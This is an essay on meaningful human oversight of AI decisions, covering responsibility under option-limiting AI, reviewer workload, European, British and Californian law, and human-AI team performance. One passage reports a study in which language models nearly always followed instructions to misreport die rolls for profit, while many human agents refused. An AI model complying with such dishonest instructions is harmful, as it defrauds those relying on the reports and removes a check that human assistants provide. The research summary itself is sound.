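An AI system can take away a person's causal power gradually, by ruling out options until there is nothing left to choose between. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects people's sense of responsibility. The study recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant oversaw a simulated self-flying delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound announced a critical situation, such as strong wind, a failed propeller or an obstacle, and the display highlighted the relevant readings. When the video ended, six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

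One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In each of the first nine situations, only one action would save the drone, and the system never greyed it out. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. Afterwards they rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

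People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in each of the groups with two, four or six actions. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. People with one action did not compensate by holding the system's developer more responsible. The paper's abstract reports no change in how they judged the AI system either, but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

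The one-action group decided faster and more accurately than the others, as expected, since their only available action was correct in all nine rounds that counted towards accuracy. The main comparison showed no significant differences in accuracy among the groups with two, four and six actions. But in their 2024 paper on the same experiment, Faas and colleagues used a second statistical model and estimated that people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two at the start of the task. Removing bad options may therefore help somewhat even when the person still has a choice.

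The result is more troubling in the tenth situation, where nobody in any group could have saved the drone. Nobody had causal power over the crash, as Sterz and colleagues define it, yet people who had picked from two or more actions felt more responsible than people who had been given one. A team leader who picks one of 30 generated plans might similarly feel that she has decided, even if all 30 send buses over the closed bridge. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to exploit this effect by offering pseudo-choices.

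All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Rejecting everything could never rescue the drone, so Faas and colleagues regard it as a pseudo-choice too. An official who can only approve a recommendation or ignore it may be in a similar position.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. The participants were members of the public, presumably with little experience of drones, and a crash in a simulation harms nobody. The AI system also made no mistakes in the nine rounds that counted. If it had ruled out the right action in three rounds out of ten, people who could select only one action could have saved the drone at most seven times in ten. Choosing among six short commands is much easier than comparing pages of generated plans, so the result may not apply to such plans.

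In the 2024 paper, people with a single action also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than most of the others, and these gaps widened over the ten rounds. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. But participants learned after every round whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more in control, so this does not show that autonomy improves decisions.

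The accuracy result supports delegation where a system is reliably better than the people overseeing it. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer where the person adds nothing to safety and cannot meaningfully be responsible. An organisation in that position could let the system decide and say openly that it does. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique that can work this way, conformal prediction, in which a program produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the program acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them, so nobody has to sign for a decision in which they had no choice. They cite research in which people and software together decided more accurately on some tasks when the person chose from such a set.

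### How many cases one person can check

An owner with real options still needs time to consider them. Suppose a reviewer receives 120 cases in an eight-hour shift. That is 480 minutes, or four minutes for each case. Suppose also that an independent check, in which the reviewer reads the records and reaches her own view, takes 15 minutes. Her review capacity is the time available divided by the time each check takes:

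480 minutes ÷ 15 minutes = 32 cases, or about 27 per cent of the 120.

She has time to check 32 of the 120 cases properly, which leaves no time for the other 88. If she instead divides her time equally, no case gets an independent check. The file could show 120 approvals either way.

This calculation overstates her capacity because it leaves no time for breaks, meetings or difficult cases. If those take an hour, she can fully check only 28 cases. She might instead spend one minute on every case to pick out the doubtful ones, which would leave six hours for 24 full checks. That helps only if a minute is enough to recognise a doubtful case, and a fluent but mistaken answer may not look doubtful.

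A team should check the 15-minute figure before relying on it. The team could time a few experienced people as they work through ten ordinary cases without seeing the AI system's answers. If managers have planned for four minutes per case and people need 15, better training is unlikely to close the gap.

The organisation can then reduce the number of cases, add reviewers or claim less about its checks. To reduce the load, it would give each reviewer no more than 32 cases a shift and let the rest wait. Checking all 120 in a day would take 30 hours of work, which means four reviewers. They may cost more than the AI system saves, so the organisation should work this out before buying the system. If it can neither reduce the load nor add reviewers, it should report that a person independently checked 32 cases, how it chose them, and that the other 88 went out without such a check.

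How it chooses the 32 matters a good deal. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could preselect outputs for review. A hiring department's tool might skip applicants whom the main system had obviously assessed fairly and send the rest to a person. But the tool then determines which cases nobody looks at, and its own mistakes may never reach a reviewer. Adding some randomly chosen cases to those under review would give people a chance to notice those mistakes.

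Reviewing cases one by one can also defeat the purpose of using AI. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour, replying to some, declining others and arranging meetings. If she approved every action, she would lose the time the agent was meant to save. They propose that she set rules and priorities in advance and specify when the agent must hand a message back to her. She would inspect the records afterwards and revise the rules. She is then responsible for the rules and decides the cases that come back to her, but she has not decided each reply and should not claim that she has.

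### "Solely automated" in European and British law

Whether a person really made a decision can also be a legal question. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if those decisions affect their legal position or have a similarly significant effect on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the result themselves.

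In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities tried to stop organisations from getting around the word "solely" by having someone press a button at the end of the process. Under these guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions of this kind.

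The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay loans. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because only the lender would count as having made a decision, and the lender lacked the agency's ability to explain the score.

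The ruling fits the argument that a signature does not show who decided. It gives more weight to the score's influence on the lender than to the fact that a person at the lender acted last. But it concerned a numerical prediction about an individual, and a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover a recommendation written by a chatbot.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the right with a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) fears that automated decisions would become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. In June a compromise among national governments was heading to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*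 (2026). In mid-October Rijo still described Article 22 as the provision that restricts automated decisions in the EU.

Britain has moved from a general prohibition on solely automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, to a more permissive system with safeguards, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026). The new law, in force since 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

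The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator, explains that phrase in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what the person involved should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
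- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria cover causal power and epistemic access well. They do not explicitly mention tiredness or targets that reward agreement, although either could make a review ineffective.

The draft applies the criteria to every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who is often late. The decision to issue a warning is human because a personnel manager reviews the data and makes it. In another example, a bank's decision whether to offer customers a higher credit limit is automated because software makes it and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome.

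The draft also rules out relying on spot checks, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If the 120 cases in the example were significant decisions about people in Britain, the 88 that nobody looked at would count as automated. If the reviewer instead spent four minutes on each case, whether the decisions counted as automated would depend on whether she could genuinely assess a case in that time. The same reasoning limits what Baum and colleagues' proposal can achieve in British law. Setting good rules for an AI agent may be responsible management, but the agent's significant decisions about individuals would still count as automated.

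British employers can therefore either redesign the process so that people are meaningfully involved or accept that it is automated and apply the safeguards, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or ask for a human to intervene. So an organisation that admits its reviewers checked only 32 cases can still make many kinds of decision lawfully by applying these safeguards, although stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health data.

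The definition is law, but the guidance was still a draft in the autumn. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 29 May, that final guidance was due in the summer, and that a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

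### The EU's AI Act and California's law on firing

The GDPR and its British counterpart regulate decisions about people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the people doing so must be able to:

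- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these articles, but fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the Act regulates what people do and not why. They also point out that Article 14 requires people to understand a system's output but does not mention its input. A person who cannot see what went into a recommendation may be unable to tell that it is based on an old map or the wrong patient's records.

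Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, whereas the British draft concerns what they do in each case. A provider could supply a system with clear explanations and a working override to an office where nobody has time to use either. The Act comes closest to regulating the decision itself in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

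The EU has postponed these duties. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), the Council adopted a law amending the AI Act on 29 June 2026. The National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

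On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.

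A reviewer who has to corroborate a dismissal, rather than decide on it herself, starts from the machine's answer and looks for support, and she may well find some in a long personnel file. The law also lets her use the same data as the system, which might reveal a faulty calculation but probably not a faulty record. An earlier version of the bill, which a California Legislature committee analysed in June, would have required an investigation as well as compiling supporting information.

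Even so, the final law makes it harder for an employer to dismiss someone by default. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. A reviewer in California will therefore have to find something that supports the recommendation, whereas in an ordinary approval process it goes through if she finds nothing wrong. The employee must also receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated its output, as the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains.

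Much will depend on the word "primarily", which the law does not define. An employer could avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that a manager made the decision and only took the software's score into account. Courts would then have to determine how strongly the score influenced the manager, much as the SCHUFA ruling requires in Europe. The law is also narrower than a bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions.

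None of these laws would clearly cover the flood team's choice of plan. Choosing which district evacuates first affects thousands of people, but it is not obviously a decision about any one of them, and it does not involve dismissing an employee. The AI Act would apply only if the planning tool fell into one of its high-risk categories. The town would have to put the four conditions into its own emergency rules, and could test them in an exercise before the rainy season.

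## Choosing which parts of the work AI does

Once a decision has an owner, the team can choose how much of the work leading up to it AI will do. The flood team could use the same software to collect road reports or to send out the evacuation order, but the head would have a much larger part in the decision in the first case. Many organisations expect to hand over more. In a global survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), 10 per cent said they had given AI decision-making powers, and respondents expected this to reach 35 per cent within three years, according to BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025).

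### Six roles for AI

An AI system can gather material, propose options, criticise them, rank them, recommend one or act. Its influence generally grows in that order, because people have less left to decide.

| AI's role | What people still judge | What they easily lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering material | What the facts mean and whether they need more | Facts that the system left out, since nothing marks the gap |
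| Proposing options | Which option to choose and whether any is good enough | Options that do not fit the system's frame |
| Criticising options | Which objections matter | Their own search for faults, especially in an option that drew no criticism |
| Ranking options | Whether the order suits this case | The weighing of one goal against another |
| Recommending one | Whether to accept it | The comparison with the alternatives |
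| Acting | Which cases to hand over, within what limits | The chance to catch a mistake before it does harm |

The order in the table is only a rough guide. Even when AI only gathers material, a summary of road reports that omits the closed bridge could settle the flood team's choice before anyone sees a plan. When AI proposes options, as the US Air Force has tried in its planning, people still make the choice, but the AI influences what they choose between. Having AI criticize a plan can leave people with more of the decision than the table suggests. If the police officer draws up the plan and the tool only looks for faults in it, she still decides how to frame the problem.

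People who let AI rank their options may not realise they have also given up a judgement about how to weigh them. Suppose plan A clears the low-lying district in 60 minutes but leaves 12 residents waiting for separate help, while plan B takes 75 minutes and leaves two. If each waiting resident counts as one extra minute, A scores 72 and B 77, so A ranks first because its score is lower. If each counts as two minutes, A scores 84 and B 79, and the order reverses. Someone has to judge how many minutes a waiting resident should count for, but a reader who sees only the ranked list cannot tell that this judgement was made.

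A tool's role can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. For example, its summaries may start to include a "suggested next step", or its lists of options may start to put the best one first. BCG warns that organisations tend to give successful AI agents more autonomy through upgrades that may not trigger a full review. The team should record which role it has given the tool and treat any change of role as a new decision that someone is responsible for.

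### Human involvement as a computation

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify arrangements by what the person contributes. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a theoretical computer that can pause during a calculation, send a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continue from the answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat the whole decision process, including its software, as the machine and the person as the oracle.

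Their classification depends on whether the person's answer can change the result. They call a question to the person a "real query" if the calculation can branch at that point and the branches can lead to different outputs. The power to stop the machine does not count, because stopping it produces no output. They distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with software that plans a car journey:

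- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The driver enters a destination, sees one route, and takes it or ignores it. The software computes what mathematicians call a total function, so its output would be the same whoever was watching.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one real query, and the person's answer is the final output. The software offers the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient and the most reliable, and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a "many-one reduction".
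- **Involved interaction** has more than one real query, potentially with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling, and the software asks when, with whom and what she needs to bring. It might end up suggesting a train or a different day. This corresponds to a "Turing reduction", which lets the machine consult the oracle repeatedly.

If the head of the flood team can only approve or reject the top plan, she is a trivial monitor, though most organisations would say they had a human in the loop. Choosing among all 30 plans is an endpoint action. The interaction becomes involved if the social-care officer can tell the tool halfway through that 14 residents need a lift, and the tool then revises the plans to account for them. This exchange must also be able to continue for as long as the team needs.

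Chiodo and colleagues point out that the mathematics does not account for human limits. In computing terms, a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to a single menu of every possible combination of answers, but that menu would have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, and nobody could choose sensibly from it. They therefore combine the classification with a list of ways arrangements fail, from faulty software to tired reviewers and unreasonable laws.

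One of their examples of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before it, about the time a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, and she alone faced criminal liability, although investigators had criticised the company's safety culture. An endpoint action can fail just as badly if the person receives too little information. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in 2019, the alarm system did not give the employee on duty the fire's exact location. A guard climbed to the wrong attic, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

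Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because people can bring in their knowledge and values early, and may notice a fault before it affects the result. They accept that it is not always better. For high-stakes systems, they want the law to require companies to design for at least an endpoint action.

They also claim that close interaction has an unavoidable drawback. Each real query adds paths that the calculation might take, which makes the outcome harder to predict and, afterwards, harder to explain. An investigator can point to one human choice after an endpoint action. In a long exchange, though, each answer changes the next question and each question changes how the person sees the problem, so even a complete log may not show whose contribution led to the failure.

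The paper describes this trade-off inconsistently. Its abstract presents a trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining the AI technically. This fits the idea that close interaction exposes the software's intermediate steps while blurring who caused what. But the section on responsibility says explainability falls as people become more involved, leaving gaps in responsibility, so both would get worse together. The argument best supports a trade-off between how much a person can influence a result and how easily others can trace that result to one contributor.

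Chiodo and colleagues do not prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. More queries allow more possible paths, but a log records the path that people and software took. How well an investigator can interpret that log is a practical question. Tracing causes is also only part of establishing responsibility. A team that named a decision owner beforehand knows who has to answer for the plan, even if nobody can tell which of 40 messages introduced the flaw.

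Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts deciding legal liability might learn from British asbestos cases in which a worker had several employers and doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable for damages in proportion to its share of the worker's exposure. Parliament soon reversed that rule for this cancer, but the principle could help to divide liability among a developer, an employer and a reviewer, so that it does not all fall on the last person involved in the decision.

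### Whether people and AI do better together

Chiodo and colleagues focus on preventing harm and set aside how well people and AI perform on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines average performance by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, as a human in the loop usually does.

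People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect (Hedges' *g*) of +0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better, with an average effect of −0.23. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The loss came mainly from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of answers (−0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced open-ended work such as text or images, the combination produced a gain (+0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results and might be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

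It mattered even more who was better at the task. When people outperformed AI, the combination beat both (+0.46), but when AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than AI alone (−0.54). An experiment that used the same design for different tasks illustrates this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
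| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the software. Someone whose judgments of hotel reviews are close to guesses has little basis for deciding when to overrule the software. Showing people explanations or the software's confidence made no significant difference on average.

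Most of those experiments used AI from before the generative boom. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update the same researchers published in October 2026, covers generative AI and pools 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI system alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed unusual experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

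The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is the most useful finding for a team assigning roles but one of the least certain, because the experiments differed in many other ways and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Unlike the earlier paper, the update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain.

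Both analyses set a demanding standard, because researchers learn after an experiment whether the person or the AI system was better, while a team has to judge this beforehand. The studies also mostly measured performance on short tasks, so they do not show whether people kept their skills or could explain their decisions.

Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *Material for Thought*, infer from the earlier analysis that designers should stop treating people mainly as judges of AI's output. They compare generated text to a potter's clay, as material for a person to shape, observe, disturb and select from. In Loom, their prototype for fiction writers, an author invents characters, watches AI play them and adds an event, such as a power cut, when the story becomes too tame. They argue for this approach but have not tested whether it improves the writing. The argument applies only partly to the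 flood team, because writing 30 plans is a creation task but choosing one is a decision, and better plans would not necessarily make the team better at choosing.

### How readily people hand work over

People tend to leave more of the work to an AI partner than to a human one. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 Americans with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, write, edit and choose images, but only people could submit an advertisement. Participants did not know in advance what kind of partner they had, though nearly all those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

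Ju and Aral compared people who made advertisements with an AI partner and people who made them with a human partner. AI partners did 58 per cent of the work on the text, compared with 50 per cent for human partners. People with an AI partner made 73 per cent fewer direct edits and submitted 50 per cent more advertisements each. Independent raters preferred their text but liked their images less, and their advertisements resembled one another more. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two groups performed about equally well. The productivity gain is hard to interpret because human pairs had to agree on each submission and nobody worked alone.

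The 58 per cent figure measures who wrote the words. A participant could have let the agent write most of the text and still judged every line carefully, so the figure is weaker evidence that participants let AI settle questions. The agent did more of the writing in the minutes around a participant's praise for its work, which is more revealing. People seemed to hand over more as they learned what the agent could do, which is sensible if the early tasks resemble the later ones.

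Delegation can also let people obtain a result without having to ask for it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported ten rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent of those who had to write explicit rules for a machine to report on their behalf. About 50 per cent were honest when they chose example data to train the machine, and about 15 per cent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

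Only one of the dial's seven settings was fully honest, so even a slight move away from it counted as partly dishonest. But the main results held when the researchers measured the reported rolls instead. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and those who delegated were dishonest at similar rates. The results suggest that people find it easier to request something they would not do themselves if they can state a goal and leave the method to a machine. An insurance manager who tells software to "reduce avoidable days" may likewise never have to say which patients should go home.

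Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people writing instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. But about half the human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to follow them, whereas the language models nearly always complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, an organisation that delegates work to software can lose the safeguard of a human assistant who might object.

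Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect may depend on what people have to specify beforehand, since setting a contribution policy requires them to think about the whole game, whereas they can turn a profit dial without thinking about individual lies.

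Professionals who build AI into their work are more cautious about who owns the outcome. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. Participants generally accepted language models as tools whose suggestions they could reject, and welcomed them as partners in brainstorming and early design, where ideas were still provisional. They hesitated when a model contributed to a shared judgement. One user-experience researcher explained that "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

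Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed people at three companies. Some teams narrowed the model's task or added review steps until its role was clear, while others gave up on a model that might have improved their results. One engineer recalled that "the breakthrough wasn't making the model better" but clarifying its role. The interviews show how people reasoned, but the study did not measure whether clearer roles led to better decisions.

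The way a team describes its software may also affect how well people check its work. In a study of more than 1,200 managers, those who encountered AI described as an "employee" found 18 per cent fewer errors, according to BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). They also assigned nine percentage points less of the responsibility for errors to individuals and eight points more to AI. BCG advises companies on AI, so independent researchers should repeat the study, but teams can easily avoid the word "employee" in the meantime.

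### The case for letting AI decide

Where an AI system is reliably more accurate than the people who would review it, requiring their approval can cause errors. At the accuracy rates in the hotel-review experiment, AI alone would misjudge 270 of every 1,000 reviews, and people working with it would misjudge 310. Forty extra mistakes about hotel reviews do little harm, but if requiring a person's approval led to 40 more missed strokes, patients could die.

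Review also takes time. A patient may deteriorate while waiting for someone to sign off on a scan, and a specialist who spends an hour confirming correct answers has less time for doubtful cases. Money spent on unhelpful review could pay for treatment instead. Requiring human review may therefore do more harm than delegating the work to AI, even if it looks cautious.

A signature does not preserve responsibility if the signer knows she cannot improve on the system's answers, because she then has no good reason to reject one. A medical director who tests the system, chooses which cases it will handle and publishes the results has made a real decision and can defend it. On this view, people keep responsibility by deciding carefully what to delegate, and adding approvals can obscure who made that choice.

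Radiology provides some of the best evidence for this argument. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions about chest X-rays. The predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The researchers concluded that, unless people learn to use such predictions better, hospitals should usually assign a case to either a radiologist or AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

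Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol build on such findings in *Beyond Assistance* (2025), proposing separate roles for radiologists and AI. AI could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan, or the radiologist could interpret the scan first and AI could then help write the report. Hospitals could also divide the cases, with AI handling the straightforward ones and radiologists the complex ones. Only this last arrangement would let AI settle the diagnosis for some patients.

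A Swedish breast-screening trial, reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, tested a limited form of delegation among about 80,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. For half of the women, software estimated the risk of cancer, and that estimate determined whether one radiologist or two read the scan. Radiologists in that group did 44 per cent less reading and found 6.1 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. They also saw the software's markings on suspicious areas, so the higher detection rate cannot be credited entirely to the division of labour. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports delegating the second reading more than it supports removing people altogether.

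The case for delegation depends on knowing that the AI system is better at the cases it will receive. Researchers could establish this for hotel reviews because they knew which ones were fake. A system that makes fewer mistakes on average may still make worse ones, or repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. These are reasons to test a system before delegating to it and to limit what it handles, but they do not justify having a reviewer who makes the results worse.

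The flood team can't check whether the tool chooses better than the head does, because nobody has a record of hundreds of similar evacuations. But the hydrologist can compare years of river forecasts with later gauge readings. If the software's forecasts have been consistently more accurate than hers, the team should not override them.

### Four questions before assigning a role

A team can decide how much to let AI do by asking whether anyone could catch a mistake in time, whether the team could reverse it, how much harm it would do, and who would be responsible for it.

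A mistake that can be corrected may still be hard to undo if the correction comes late. The flood team can fix an error in a draft message to residents before it affects anyone. If the team sends a correction afterwards, some people will already have left for the wrong shelter. A person should therefore decide before anything takes effect, provided that her involvement improves the decision, unless mistakes are easy to undo, in which case AI can act and people can correct it.

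An output is checkable if someone can test it against something other than itself before it matters. The transport officer can check a list of available buses by calling the depot. Nobody can check in 90 minutes whether one evacuation plan is the best of 30, although people can check the facts the plan relies on. An organisation should be especially reluctant to delegate a judgement to AI if it would not learn of a mistake even afterwards.

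High stakes do not automatically justify human review. Considering accuracy alone, review is worthwhile if:

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × cost of an error > cost of the review

Suppose AI alone is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a reviewer reduces this to 3 per cent, and each review costs £6. If an error costs £200, review saves an average of £4 per case, which is less than it costs. If an error costs £2,000, review saves £40 per case and is worth doing. But if the reviewer raises the error rate to 6 per cent, as can happen when the AI system is better than she is, her involvement does more harm the more an error costs. The organisation would then need a better reviewer, a different division of the work or another reason for review, such as a person's legal right to it.

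Businesses use similar criteria. The AI Decision Matrix from MIT CISR, a research centre that studies how companies use information technology, divides decisions between people and AI according to how ambiguous and risky they are. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with One New Zealand, a telecoms company whose AI agents resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in its app. The company judged that having a person answer each question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. It also uses AI to generate ideas for marketing campaigns, where the right answer is unclear but a poor idea does little damage.

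Ambiguity and risk do not show who would have to explain a mistake. Before assigning the role, a team should ask that person whether she would defend the arrangement to someone it had harmed. For the flood team, the answers might look like this:

| Task | If it goes wrong | Who answers | Role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the river forecast | The next gauge reading exposes the error | Hydrologist | Acts, within limits she sets |
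| Assigning drivers to buses | The depot can swap them within minutes | Transport officer | Recommends |
| Listing residents who need help | Someone may be left behind | Social-care officer | Gathers names for her to check |
| Choosing the evacuation plan | Buses may drive into deep water | Head of the team | Proposes and criticises options |

The head might still give the tool a larger role if only ten minutes remained and the alternative was to send no buses. She would then have to explain why she had relied on it, which would be easier if the team had agreed beforehand when doing so was acceptable.

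## Forming a view of the situation before seeing the AI's

A team that gives AI a role still has to decide when to look at what it produces. If people read an AI summary first, they may find it hard to see the situation any other way. Forming their own view beforehand might prevent this. An experiment in 2021 seemed to support this approach, but a medical trial published in November 2026 found no benefit.

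### How people work out what is going on

Weick described sensemaking mainly as something people do together in organisations. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how individuals do it. *Data-Frame Theory*, on Klein's website, dates their account to 2006, though his team had drafted a version for the US Army by 2002. The theory has caught on more than any other theory of sensemaking among researchers who study decisions in natural settings, according to *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*.

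*FOCUS*, the report on the Army work (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. The first one or two important facts act as anchors and suggest a frame. The frame then guides what the person looks for, and new facts either fit it or cast doubt on it.

Suppose the flood team hears of water in Mill Street, although the river gauge still reads half a metre below the bank. Someone who thinks the river is flooding will take the report to mean that the flood has come early, while someone who suspects a blocked drain will see a local nuisance. Sieck and colleagues identify six things people do with frames, and the flood team might do any of them.

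| Activity | What the flood team might do |
|---|---|
| Seeking a frame | Ask what could put water in a street when the river is below its bank |
| Elaborating it | Call people in neighbouring streets to find out how far the river water has spread |
| Questioning it | Ask why the gauge and the report disagree |
| Preserving it | Decide that the gauge is faulty and continue to blame the river |
| Comparing frames | Look for a fact that would tell a flooding river from a blocked drain |
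| Reframing | Stop blaming the river and send someone to clear the drain |

Keeping a frame despite conflicting evidence is often sensible, because the evidence may be wrong, as when a gauge fails. It becomes dangerous when people explain away one conflicting fact after another, using arguments that Sieck and colleagues call "knowledge shields".

Experts in this research asked better questions than novices, although both followed the same process. In one test, participants read about Serb students in Kosovo who travelled to college by bus under American military escort. As the Army withdrew its armoured vehicles, the number of passengers fell from 60 to 80 a day to ten. Half of the experts asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 10 per cent of laypeople and 4 per cent of trained novices. The students had stopped because their mothers would not let them go. Only three participants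 suggested anything like this, yet average confidence was at least 70 per cent in every group and tended to rise as people talked the case through.

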